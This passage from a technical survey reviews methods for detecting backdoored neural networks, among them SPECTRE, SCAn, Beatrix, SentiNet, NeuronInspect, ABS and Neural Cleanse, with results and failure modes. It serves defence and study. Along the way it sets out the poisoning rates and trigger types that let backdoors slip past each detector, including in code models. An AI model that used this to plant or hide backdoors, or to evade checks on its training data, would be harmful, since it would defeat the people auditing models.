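where D is the distance between the two group means. D must be about 11σ at 5% poison and 35σ at 0.5%. The proof allows for distributions of almost any shape, so most real cases should need less.

The reason that r matters is easiest to see from the variance along the line joining the two means. If each group has a variance of 1 in every direction, the variance of the whole class along that line is

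1 + r(1 − r)D²

The second term also determines whether 2-means finds the poison. For a distance of 6, the variance is 4.24 at 10% poison, 2.71 at 5%, 1.36 at 1% and 1.18 at 0.5%. The poisoned samples are equally far away in each case, but they add little to the class's variance when there are only a few of them.

This becomes a problem when clean samples vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose brightness gives the speed limit signs a variance of 2 in a direction unrelated to the trigger. At 5% poison, v still points mostly towards the trigger. Below about 2.9%, it points along brightness instead, so at 0.5% the method removes the brightest and darkest signs.

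The score also fails when too much of the class is poisoned. If half the class is poisoned, the mean lies midway between the clean and poisoned samples, so both groups get the same scores. This might explain a result in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), where Spectral Signatures had an AUC of only 0.545 on CIFAR-10 at 10% poison and clustering caught none of the poisoned samples. If the 10% refers to the whole training set and there was a single target class, about half of that class was poisoned. Tran and colleagues instead measured their 10% relative to the clean images of one class.

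### SPECTRE: correcting for clean variation

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) drop the Spectral Signatures assumption that the poison lies along the direction of greatest variance. They found that it commonly lies in directions where clean samples vary little, so Spectral Signatures tests the wrong direction.

Their remedy is whitening, which rescales the activations so that clean samples have a variance of 1 in every direction:

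h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2) (h − μ̂)

Here μ̂ and Σ̂ are the estimated mean and covariance of the clean samples. In the brightness example, whitening reduces the brightness variance from 2 to 1 and leaves the variance along the trigger direction at 1.18, which is now the largest.

The defender doesn't know which samples are clean, so the ordinary covariance of the class includes the poison. Whitening with it would bring the variance down to 1 in every direction, including the trigger's. SPECTRE therefore uses robust estimators, which are guaranteed to be accurate when a limited share of the data is corrupt and the rest follows a normal distribution. The number of samples they need grows roughly with the square of the number of dimensions, and Hayase and colleagues had only 5,000 images per class, with 4,096 activations each. So SPECTRE first reduces the activations to their top k directions. If k is too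 small, the trigger's direction may be lost, and if it is too large, the estimates become unreliable. The method tries many values and keeps the one that makes the outliers stand out most.

After whitening, it scores each sample by

τ = h̃ᵀ Q h̃ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp( α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1) )

where Σ̃ is the covariance of the whitened class, poison included, ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest variance in any direction, and I is the identity matrix, which is what Σ̃ would be if every sample were clean. Q gives more weight to directions with excess variance. With α = 0, all directions count equally and the score is the squared length of the vector divided by k. With a very large α, only the top direction counts, as in Spectral Signatures. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, because poison may stand out in one direction or in several.

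They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 by removing the suspect samples, retraining, and measuring the attack success rate again:

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral Signatures | 2-means clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| Single pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| Single pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
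| Wave across the image | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |
| Wave across the image | 250 | 96.1% | 96.8% | 93.3% | 0.1% |
| Wave across the image | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 88.9% | 0.0% |

With the pixel trigger, Spectral Signatures stopped working somewhere between 500 and 250 poisoned images, but the backdoor still worked with 125. At 125, the defence apparently made things worse by removing clean images and keeping the poisoned ones. With the wave trigger, the defence failed even at 500, so its success doesn't depend only on the poisoning rate.

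The result for 250 pixels conflicts with that of Tran and colleagues, who removed most or all of the poison at the same 5% rate. The difference may be because some of their triggers were larger than a pixel and they reported the layer that worked best on average. Either way, the success of Spectral Signatures at this rate seems to depend on details that a defender cannot check.

Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE on several versions of the clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues, in which poisoned images keep their correct labels. SPECTRE removed every poisoned image in every version. Spectral Signatures was less reliable, especially when few images were poisoned. In one version, it removed all 250 poisoned images but found only 1 of 125 and none of 62, although the backdoor worked on more than 84% of triggered images at both of these lower poisoning rates. In another version, it found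 47 of 250.

Whitening and robust estimation both helped. Of 125 poisoned images with a single-pixel trigger, the method removed none without whitening, 51 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance, and 124 when it whitened with the robust covariance. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* proves that, in a simplified setting, a training scheme that filters data with SPECTRE prevents the network from learning the backdoor.

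SPECTRE needs an estimate of the poisoned share but no clean samples. It can also identify the target class by selecting the class with the highest average outlier score, which was correct in every experiment where the attack success rate exceeded 33%. But it selects a class even when the dataset is clean. All these experiments used CIFAR-10.

Backdoor attacks that poison only a small share of the training data are a realistic concern outside images as well. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tested models that process source code and found that every attack configuration reached 100% success, even when only 1% of the data was poisoned.

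### SCAn: one group or two

SPECTRE has to estimate the clean variation of a class from data that may include poison. SCAn, the defence that Tang and colleagues proposed alongside their source-specific backdoor, estimates it from other classes. Any road sign can be in shadow, tilted or out of focus, and a smile changes one face in much the same way as another. SCAn therefore treats an activation vector as the sum of two parts,

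h = μₜ + e

where μₜ is the identity of class t and e is a variation that follows the same distribution in every class. All samples in a clean class share one identity. In the target class of an attack, the clean samples have the identity μ₁ and the poisoned ones μ₂.

The method first estimates S, the covariance of e, from a small set of clean samples from all classes. For each class in the suspect data, it then assigns the samples at random to two groups, computes the two identities, moves each sample to the group that fits it better, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. Finally, it measures how much better two groups describe the class than one:

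J = Σ [ (h − μₜ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μₜ) − (h − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μⱼ) ]

where the sum runs over all samples in the class and μⱼ is the identity of the group that a sample belongs to. This is a likelihood ratio test. J is twice the logarithm of how many times more probable the data are under the two-group model.

Two groups fit the activations better than one even in a clean class, so SCAn compares each class's J with the median J across all classes. It divides the distance from the median by the typical spread of the J values and flags the class if the result exceeds 7.39. Unlike Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE, SCAn can therefore report that no class is poisoned.

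SCAn relaxes the requirement that poisoned samples stand out within their own class. The poisoned samples of a source-specific backdoor overlap with the clean ones when plotted along the two directions of greatest variance. Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 networks with such backdoors on traffic signs. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the target classes, SCAn falsely flagged 0.15% of the clean classes, while Activation Clustering falsely flagged 77.5%. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 0% and 21.1%. Against ordinary backdoors, neither method raised any false alarms with thresholds set the same way.

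However, the traffic-sign result comes from a poisoning rate that makes detection easy. The team added 800 poisoned images to a target class in a dataset that averages about 900 images per class, so nearly half of the class was poison. Since each term in J is a squared distance after whitening, SCAn's split is close to 2-means on whitened data and should have the same trouble with rare poison. If the groups are 6 standard deviations apart, separating 5% poison adds about 1.71 per sample to J, while separating 0.5% poison adds only 0.18. Splitting clean data through the middle adds about 0.64, so at 0.5% poison the algorithm would probably settle on a meaningless split.

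SCAn can also check inputs to a deployed model one at a time, but Tang and colleagues estimate that it becomes reliable only after about 50 triggered images have arrived. That is far too late for a face recognition system that controls a door.

The method needs little clean data. Most experiments used 10% of the dataset or less, and it still worked with 0.3%. It tolerated poisoning of up to 17% of each class in the supposedly clean set. With 1% clean data, it began to miss infected classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers, each with its own target. It also requires most classes to be clean, because it compares them with the median.

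### Beatrix: correlations between features

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, object that SCAn looks only for a difference in means and assumes that activations follow a normal distribution. In networks with sample-specific triggers, they found that about 60% of the features failed a standard normality test. The means of the clean and poisoned groups are also less distinct when every input has its own trigger.

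Beatrix looks at how features occur together. In a convolutional network, a layer consists of channels, each of which records how strongly one feature is present at each position in the image. If v is a table of activations with a row for each channel and a column for each position, the Gram matrix is

G = v vᵀ

Each entry of the Gram matrix multiplies the activations of two channels position by position and adds up the results. For example, with two positions, both channels might have activations (4, 0) in a clean image, but (4, 0) and (0, 4) in a triggered one. Each channel's average activation is 2 in both images, so a test on averages would not distinguish them. But the Gram entry for the pair is 16 in the clean image and 0 in the triggered one, because the two features occur in different places in the triggered image.

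More generally, if x is a vector of activations with mean m and covariance S, the expected value of xxᵀ is mmᵀ + S. Two groups with the same mean can therefore still differ in their Gram matrices. Beatrix also computes higher-order versions,

Gᵖ = (vᵖ (vᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p)

which raise the activations to the power p before multiplying and so emphasise the strongest ones. Ma and colleagues found little benefit in going beyond p = 4.

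For each class and each entry of these matrices, the method computes the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance from the median, over a few clean images. Values within 10 MADs of the median count as normal. The deviation of a value outside this range is its distance to the nearest limit divided by that limit. For example, if the clean median is 16 and the MAD is 0.5, the normal range runs from 11 to 21, and a value of 0 has a deviation of (11 − 0)/11 = 1. An image's score is its average deviation over all entries, and the defender sets the threshold using clean images.

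Beatrix's first test scores a single input to a trained model, without the training data or other triggered inputs. Its second test checks whether a whole class is infected by comparing the class's suspicious and unsuspicious samples, without assuming that they follow a particular distribution.

Ma and colleagues compared the methods by how well they picked out the infected classes. The figures are F1 scores:

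| Data and trigger | Activation Clustering | SCAn | Beatrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, same trigger on every image | 92.5% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Traffic signs, sample-specific | 11.1% | 36.9% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10, same trigger on every image | 79.1% | 91.4% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, sample-specific | 42.1% | 47.1% | 90.9% |

With a fixed trigger, Beatrix is hardly better than SCAn. The results for sample-specific triggers on traffic signs come from 43 networks, each with one infected class and 42 clean ones. The published precision and recall imply that Beatrix found 41 of the 43 infected classes and falsely flagged 6 of the 1,806 clean ones. SCAn found 19 and falsely flagged 41. Activation Clustering found 32 but falsely flagged about 500. The CIFAR-10 row is weaker evidence because it covers only ten networks.

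Beatrix also identified which of 200 classes was the target of the invisible sample-specific attack by Li and colleagues. When it checked individual traffic sign images, half of which carried a sample-specific trigger, its precision and recall were both 99.8%. That implies a false positive rate of about 0.2%, so if only one input in 10,000 carried a trigger, the operator would get roughly 20 false alarms for each real one.

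The experiments used 30 clean images per class, but eight were enough to identify the infected class, and Beatrix still worked when up to five of the 30 were poisoned. It was less successful on text. In a classifier of toxic comments, with a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 89.8% of the inputs whose trigger was a few lookalike characters and 75.2% of those whose trigger was a sentence that a language model wrote to suit each comment.

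### Where the separation holds

SCAn and Beatrix both detected backdoors for which earlier methods could not separate the clean and poisoned activations. A paper reporting that an attack breaks latent separability may therefore have shown only that the two groups overlap in a particular layer, along a particular direction or in their means. Groups that overlap in a two-dimensional plot may also be easy to separate in other dimensions.

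The choice of layer also matters. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) studied backdoors that send each class to a different target and backdoors that send triggered inputs to random wrong classes. They found that poisoned and clean samples separated in different layers for different attacks, and not reliably in the last hidden layer, which Activation Clustering uses. FLARE therefore collects unusually high or low activations from all the hidden layers before clustering. It was effective against 22 attacks, including both of these kinds.

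Poisoned samples may be much harder to detect from activations when they contain no trigger. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, replaced secure code in the training data with insecure code that did the same job, and left the task descriptions unchanged. Neither Spectral Signatures nor Activation Clustering could isolate the poisoned samples in any of three models. This attack isn't a backdoor in the usual sense, but the result supports the idea that these methods depend on the network's response to a trigger. If a poisoned sample contains nothing distinctive, nothing causes the network to represent it differently.

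For image classifiers, the most recent results are better than the early failures would suggest. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 clean samples per class to account for the normal variation in each suspect sample separately. It finds the weighted average of clean activation vectors from the same class that is closest to the suspect sample's vector, then subtracts it, leaving the part that the average does not account for. An unusual but clean image may also leave a large remainder, so SCR looks for a shift in the same direction across many samples of a class and scores each sample by how far it lies in that direction.

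On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues tested SCR against twelve attacks, mostly with 1% or 5% of the training set poisoned. These included attacks with source-specific and sample-specific triggers and four clean-label attacks. SCR detected more than 99.5% of the poisoned samples on average and at least 94% for each attack, and falsely flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones. On average, it detected more poisoned samples than any of eight other methods, including SCAn, Beatrix and a version of SPECTRE that was given the target class and the number of poisoned samples.

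The comparison covers only attacks with a success rate above 80%. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the two datasets with more classes, three of the four clean-label attacks were excluded because they fell below this threshold, so the evidence on such attacks comes mostly from CIFAR-10. SCR also assumes a single target class, because it looks for a class whose shift is unusually large compared with the others. Poisoned images that make up 1% of a training set can be a much larger share of the target class. On CIFAR-10, 500 poisoned images with altered labels make up about 9% of that class, whereas Hayase and colleagues also tested attacks with 125 or fewer.

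## Reading explanation heat maps for signs of a trigger

A heat map scores each part of an input, so it can show which part of a poisoned sample the network reacted to. Methods that compare activations can pick out the sample without showing this. If the trigger is a yellow square stuck on a stop sign, the square should be the brightest part of the map. Drawing a map doesn't require the training data, but if a customer has only clean images, they contain no trigger for the map to highlight.

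### Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM

The simplest heat map, gradient saliency, treats the network as roughly linear near one image. Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019), in *NeuronInspect*, write this as

f_y(X) ≈ w · X + b, with w = ∂f_y(X) / ∂X

where X is the image and f_y the network's score for class y. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score for "speed limit" by 0.05, the gradient at that pixel is 5. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every pixel.

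A gradient measures how much a small change in the input affects the score. If the sticker has already pushed the score as high as it will go, altering the sticker slightly may have very little effect, so the map can be dim over the sticker even though it determined the prediction.

Grad-CAM works on the feature channels in the last convolutional part of the network. It first gives each channel a weight, then adds up the weighted channels:

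αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y_c / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ )

Here y_c is the score for class c, Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of channel k at position (i, j), and Z is the number of positions. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which leaves only the regions that support class c.

Suppose one channel responds to yellow squares and has a weight of 2 for "speed limit", and another responds to octagons and has a weight of −1. At the sticker, where their activations are 3 and 1, the map has a value of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. At the rim of the sign, where their activations are 0 and 4, the weighted sum is −4, which the map shows as 0. The map therefore has a bright spot on the sticker, but the spot is coarse because the last convolutional layer has far fewer positions than the image has pixels.

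Real maps are often messier. In a backdoored face recognition network, Grad-CAM highlighted both the trigger and the person's face.

### SentiNet: testing the bright region

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, use the map only to find a suspect region, which they then test on other images. A trigger should change the network's answer wherever it appears, while a piece of an ordinary stop sign should not. For each incoming image, SentiNet

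1. draws the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and keeps every part above 15% of the maximum,
2. classifies segments of the image separately to find other classes that may be present, and subtracts the regions that support those classes,
3. pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean images and counts how many switch to the predicted class, and
4. pastes random noise of the same shape onto those images and records the network's average confidence.

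The noise controls for the size of the region. A region that covers most of a picture will change the network's answer by hiding what was there, and noise of the same size would too. A small trigger changes many answers, but noise of the same size has little effect. SentiNet fits a boundary to these two measurements on clean images and flags inputs that lie beyond it, so it needs no examples of an attack.

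On the face recognition network, it caught 365 of the 368 triggered images that fooled the network and falsely flagged one of 400 clean ones. It did worse on a road-sign network from Gu and colleagues, whose trigger was a yellow flower, catching 114 of 134 triggered images and falsely flagging 19 of 145 clean ones. Chou and colleagues think this network's coarser heat maps caused the drop. Grad-CAM used a layer with a 12 × 12 grid, compared with 16 × 16 in the face network, so the cut-out regions probably included parts of the sign as well as the flower.

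Huang and colleagues object that discovering a backdoor only when a triggered input arrives is too late. That seems too strong, since an operator can still refuse to act on a flagged image. The delay is a more serious problem for a car. Chou and colleagues estimate it at 2.5 seconds per image even with efficient code, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 35 metres in that time.

### How much of a known trigger the maps find

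SentiNet depends on the map covering the trigger. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, tested this with backdoored networks, where the experimenter knows exactly which pixels caused the wrong answer. They trained 36 image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Half had one target class and a grey square as the trigger. The others had eight targets, each with its own trigger. For 100 test images, the team drew a box around the brightest region of each map and compared it with the true trigger using four measures:

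- Intersection over union (IOU) is the area shared by the two boxes divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match.
- The recovering rate is the share of images that return to their true class after the team replaces everything in the detected box with the original pixels.
- The recovering difference is the share of pixels that still differ from the original after this repair.
- The computation cost is the average time needed to draw a map.

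Of the seven explanation methods, four use gradients. Guided backpropagation is gradient saliency with negative signals removed on the way back through the network, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies its map by the Grad-CAM map. The other three alter the image and watch the output, so they need only black-box access. Occlusion slides a blank window across the picture, and feature ablation blanks out fixed groups of pixels. LIME hides many different combinations of regions and fits a linear model that predicts the output from the regions left visible. These are the averages of the published scores over the 18 networks of each kind:

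| Method | IOU, one target | Recovering rate, one target | IOU, eight targets | Recovering rate, eight targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.46 | 74% | 0.42 | 78% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 73% | 0.48 | 63% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 60% | 0.29 | 68% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 74% | 0.53 | 66% |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 58% | 0.51 | 87% |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 71% | 0.44 | 82% |
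| LIME | 0.43 | 82% | 0.34 | 97% |

LIME had the best recovering rates, and Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME can identify entire triggers with high confidence. But its IOU was mediocre, probably because its boxes covered the trigger and a good deal more. A box of 80 × 80 pixels around a 40 × 40 trigger removes the whole trigger but has an IOU of only 0.25, and a box around the entire picture would have a perfect recovering rate. LIME also did worse on large triggers. With a single target, its recovering rate averaged 94% for squares 20 pixels wide and 67% for squares 60 pixels wide. The recovering difference rose with trigger size for the other methods too.

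The gradient methods failed in different ways on different networks. On VGG-16, saliency found only the edges of large triggers, so the middle stayed in the image and still set off the backdoor. Grad-CAM usually covered the whole trigger on ResNet-50 but only a small patch inside it on the other two architectures. Guided Grad-CAM had the best average overlap with the trigger. Occlusion and feature ablation, which divide the image in advance, did worse when the trigger could appear anywhere.

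The black-box methods were also much slower because they run the network on many altered copies of the image. Feature ablation took more than 75 seconds per image on VGG-16.

### Triggers spread over the whole image

A box does not help locate a trigger that is spread across the image. Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026), in *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, trained networks to detect tumours in brain scans. One trigger raised every black background pixel by a single brightness level and had an attack success rate of 100%. Another shifted pixels slightly according to Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern, and had a success rate of 96%.

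They scored three kinds of heat map with deletion and insertion curves, which don't require a box. For deletion, they ranked the pixels by brightness in the map, removed them 250 at a time, and tracked the network's confidence in its original answer. If the brightest pixels matter most to that answer, confidence should fall quickly. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so confidence should rise quickly.

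In the example Nikulins and colleagues show for the background trigger, gradient saliency highlighted the background, but guided Grad-CAM and a method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient highlighted other parts of the picture. Even for saliency, confidence fell slowly during deletion, probably because the remaining background still contained enough of the trigger, so a slow fall doesn't mean that the map was wrong. For the Perlin trigger, the curves were too noisy to give a stable ranking, which they attribute to the trigger lying over the same tissue that the network uses for its normal diagnosis.

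These curves average only 25 images per trigger. They also depend on what replaces a deleted pixel, and the team used black, noise or white for different triggers because those choices gave the best results.

### NeuronInspect: comparing classes on clean images

A customer with only clean images can compute a heat map for any class, including ones the network did not predict. For a clean stop sign, a map for "speed limit" shows which pixels would raise the "speed limit" score. Huang and colleagues expect the map for a backdoor's target class to look unusual, because the network has learned to respond to the place where the trigger would appear, even when the trigger is absent.

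NeuronInspect uses a modified form of gradient saliency. It takes the scores before the final normalising step, since a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall, and it discards negative gradients on the way back. For each class, it then computes three measures of the maps M:

sparseness = Σ |M(i, j)|

smoothness = Σ |∇²M(i, j)|

persistence = Σ T(M₁) ⊕ T(M₂) ⊕ … ⊕ T(Mₖ)

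The first adds up the brightness, which is low if the map highlights only a small area. In the second, ∇² compares each pixel with its neighbours, so the sum is low if the bright pixels form a smooth patch. In the third, T reduces each map to bright and dark pixels, and ⊕ (exclusive or) marks pixels where two maps disagree. A low value should mean that the bright area stays in place from one image to the next. With more than two maps, the formula counts the pixels that are bright in an odd number of them, so it measures disagreement imperfectly.

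The names are confusing because a target class should have low values on all three. NeuronInspect adds the three values with fixed weights. It then measures how far each class's total falls below the median, divides that by the median absolute deviation, and flags the class if this anomaly index is above 2. For example, if the median is 100 and the median absolute deviation is 10, a class with a total of 65 has an index of 3.5.

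Huang and colleagues trained 20 networks on German traffic signs, with square triggers of different sizes, patterns and positions. NeuronInspect identified only the correct target class in all 20, with indices from 3.04 to 4.03. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a small trigger for each class, did the same in 11 and missed the target in 7, including all four networks with the largest trigger. NeuronInspect was also faster, taking 54 seconds per network compared with 557 for Neural Cleanse. On handwritten digits, NeuronInspect's indices ranged from 3.64 for a single-pixel trigger to 6.67.

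It even found a faint trigger that covered the whole image, although the test used a single network and the index was only 2.24. A clean digit network reached 1.77, so the margin is small. The false alarm rate is hard to judge because the paper reports only one clean network for each dataset. None of the clean classes in the 20 backdoored networks crossed the threshold, but these networks all shared the same dataset and target class.

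The three measures were also less useful separately than the design suggests. In a test on one traffic-sign network, sparseness and smoothness each flagged nothing, and persistence flagged two clean classes along with the target. Combining the measures worked, with persistence weighted ten times as heavily as the others. The weights were different for digits, and the paper does not explain how the team chose them. A customer with an unfamiliar network would have to set the weights without knowing whether it had a backdoor or which class was the target.

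Like SCAn, NeuronInspect needs most classes to be normal, so it could miss a backdoor that turns every digit into the next one up.

In *Rethinking Interpretation*, Akhtar and Jalwana draw one picture per class that does not depend on any particular input, so their method does not need an unusual class. It gradually builds a pattern that pushes many images towards the class, which is close to reconstructing a trigger. In three backdoored networks, the pictures for the target class contained visible traces of the trigger, such as a Nike logo in the picture for "castle". However, a person has to recognise the logo as out of place. Each picture also took about 19 minutes on VGG-16, so checking all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about 13 days. The study did not cover invisible triggers.

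### Learning from reference models

With enough reference models, a detector can learn to recognise suspicious attributions. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (Sikka, Sur and colleagues, 2020) describes one for image classifiers, developed at SRI International, a research institute in the TrojAI programme. It scores the neurons of the last hidden layer instead of the pixels. For each class, the method takes clean images that the network assigns to other classes and ranks the neurons by how much they contribute to the class being tested. It then sets the top neurons to a very high activation, a few at a time, and measures how quickly accuracy falls. If a handful of neurons encode a trigger, accuracy should fall steeply.

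The ranking can work only if the trigger neurons also respond to ordinary features. A neuron that activates only when the sticker is present, like the ones Gu and colleagues found in an earlier layer, contributes nothing on clean images. Sikka and colleagues argue that trigger neurons in the last hidden layer usually respond to both the trigger and ordinary features.

A second neural network takes the accuracy curves for all classes and estimates whether the model has a backdoor. It needs hundreds of labelled networks as examples, since the team trained it on 80% of each collection. The AUC was 0.95 for digit networks, 0.89 in TrojAI's first round and 0.75 and 0.72 in the next two, which had more architectures and more varied attacks. Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.50 in the first round, where each network had only five classes. Sikka and colleagues suspect that its outlier test needs more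 classes, and NeuronInspect would probably have the same weakness.

The results in the second round varied greatly with the attack. One version of the detector had an AUC of 0.95 when the trigger worked on every class, but 0.63 when it worked on two and 0.55 when it worked on one. The AUC was 0.83 for polygon-shaped triggers and 0.65 for photo filters, which alter the whole image.

SRI later had much better results with reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect rewards. Reese and colleagues describe tests in LavaWorld, a game where an agent has to avoid lava. A clean agent's attributions include strong negative values that steer it away from the lava, and these were missing in a backdoored agent. The detector computes gradients that measure how each part of the observation affects the scores of the possible actions and the agent's estimate of future reward.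 It combines them with the entropy of the action probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread, and passes the result to a classifier trained on known clean and backdoored agents.

The AUC was 0.99 in one round and 0.98 in another with randomised environments, without retuning. Acharya, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning*, also report that detection carried over to modified architectures. But both scores come from versions of the same game, so they are weak evidence about agents with other tasks. SRI's work in TrojAI also included attention patterns in language models.

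Diffuse triggers can be easier for a classifier of this kind to detect than small patches. *TrojanInterpret* (Pilipenko, Nutfullin and colleagues) discards the positions in a saliency map and keeps only a histogram of its values. Its detector had an average AUC of 0.84 for triggers blended into the whole image and 0.57 for small patches. A change in the overall strength of the gradients can alter the histogram, but a few unusual pixels barely affect it. The paper also reports 96% accuracy for blended triggers, which is hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.84, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

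### From a bright region to a backdoor

A heat map can show that an odd part of an image influenced the network even if the network has no backdoor. In a third experiment, Nikulins and colleagues used pen marks on photographs of skin lesions as the trigger. All three kinds of map highlighted the marks, and the network ignored the lesion. But doctors had made those marks, and 335 photographs in the dataset had them before the team changed any labels. If a clinic marked only the lesions it thought were malignant, a network trained on untampered data could learn the same shortcut and produce the same maps.

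Pasting the bright region of a heat map onto other images doesn't show whether a network has a backdoor, because the test also flags adversarial patches. An attacker optimises these patterns to fool a network without tampering with it. Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet, which uses this pasting method, with such a patch on an ordinary ImageNet network that had no backdoor. The patch fooled the network on 338 images, and SentiNet flagged 333 of them. This is useful to an operator who wants to block attacks of any kind.

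A heat map with nothing odd in it does not prove that a network is clean. Lin and colleagues show a picture of a harvester with a yellow square in the corner. Their backdoored network classified the picture as a fish, but the heat map highlighted the hay instead of the square.

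## Testing single neurons and reconstructing the trigger

A customer who has a candidate trigger can test a suspected backdoor by adding the pattern to clean images and measuring the attack success rate, and anyone can repeat the test. If a yellow square makes the network classify 90 out of 100 stop and warning signs as speed limit signs, the evidence for a backdoor doesn't depend on how someone interprets a heat map.

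Finding the trigger pattern is the hard part, because even a 32 × 32 pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, so trying every possible pattern is infeasible. Two well-known search methods appeared in 2019. ABS starts from single neurons inside the network, and Neural Cleanse starts from the network's output classes. Both need white-box access and some clean images, but no poisoned samples.

### ABS: raising one neuron's activation

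Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) based *ABS* (Artificial Brain Stimulation) on experiments in which researchers apply a current to part of a brain and observe the effect. They assume that a network with a backdoor has at least one neuron that represents the trigger, and that the right activation of this neuron produces the target class whatever else is in the picture. A defender with white-box access can test this without knowing the trigger by overwriting activations directly.

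The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the network on at least one clean image per class and record the activations.
2. Choose a neuron, hold the other activations in its layer fixed, set its own activation to a range of values, and record the score of every class.
3. Select the neurons that raise one class far more than any other.
4. For each selected neuron, search for an input pattern that drives it to the activation at which the class score peaked.
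5. Add the pattern to the other clean images and check whether the network assigns them to that class.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a network that classifies pictures as aeroplanes or cars. One neuron has an activation of 20 on a clean picture of an aeroplane. Raising it to 70 increases the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2, which changes the prediction to "car". ABS then searches for a patch that raises the activation to 70 when added to the picture. If pasting this patch onto other pictures also makes the network classify them as cars, ABS flags the network as backdoored.

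The second step tries many values because the score may rise only in a narrow range, such as around 70. Calculating the curve exactly took hours on a large network, and in the worst case the work grows as Nᵏ for k layers of N neurons. ABS therefore samples the curve and adds points wherever three neighbouring samples do not lie on a line.

Plenty of ordinary neurons also raise a class score. A neuron that responds to wheels might raise "car" and "truck" together, so ABS scores each neuron by

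score = largest rise − second-largest rise

where the rise for a class is the smallest one over all the test images from other classes. With some invented numbers, a neuron that raises "car" by 9 and "truck" by 8 scores 1, while a neuron that raises "car" by 7 and nothing else by more than 1 scores 6. Using the smallest rise excludes neurons that only work on certain pictures.

The search for a pattern filters out more false candidates. Wheels usually come with windows and doors, so the wheel neuron's activation depends on other neurons. Liu and colleagues therefore expect no pattern to drive it to the required value. A trigger has to work on any background, so its neuron is easier to activate independently.

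Because ABS sets the activation itself, it can also find a neuron that never activates on clean images, which the SRI detector would miss.

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks across six datasets and seven architectures. It detected over 90% of the backdoored networks in most settings, using only one clean image per class. They also scanned 30 networks downloaded from the internet and found suspicious behaviour in at least one, although nobody knows whether an attacker put it there.

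The main weakness of ABS is its assumption that one neuron is enough to activate the backdoor. If a backdoor needs several neurons to activate together, the defender has to stimulate groups, and a layer of 512 neurons contains 130,816 pairs and more than 22 million groups of three. ABS also assumes that the trigger works on images of every class, so it may miss a source-specific backdoor.

### Neural Cleanse: the smallest pattern for each class

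In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues measure the smallest change that makes a network assign images from all other classes to a given class, instead of testing single neurons. For an ordinary class, the change must override all the features that identify an image's true class, such as those of a stop sign. If the class is a backdoor's target, the trigger is enough, so the smallest change can be no larger than the trigger.

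They describe any possible trigger by a pattern and a mask:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Here x is the clean image, Δ holds the colours of the pattern, and the mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where m is 1, the pattern replaces the image, and where m is 0, the image stays as it was. For each class t, the method searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ |m|

over a set of clean images. The first term is large when the network does not assign the altered image to t. The second adds up the mask values, so it penalises patterns that cover many pixels. The weight λ balances the two, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that more than 99% of the images change class.

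This search is trigger inversion, and it normally returns a working pattern for every class, even in a clean network. A 99% success rate is therefore not evidence of a backdoor on its own, because the search was designed to reach it. The evidence is that one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others. Neural Cleanse measures this with an anomaly index much like the one in NeuronInspect:

index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

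The size of a mask is the sum of its values, and MAD is again the median absolute deviation. The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. The threshold is also 2, and only masks smaller than the median are considered.

Here is an example for a network that recognises the ten digits. The mask sizes are invented.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
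|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 62 | 71 | 55 | 66 | 14 | 58 | 69 | 75 | 60 | 64 |
| Anomaly index | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

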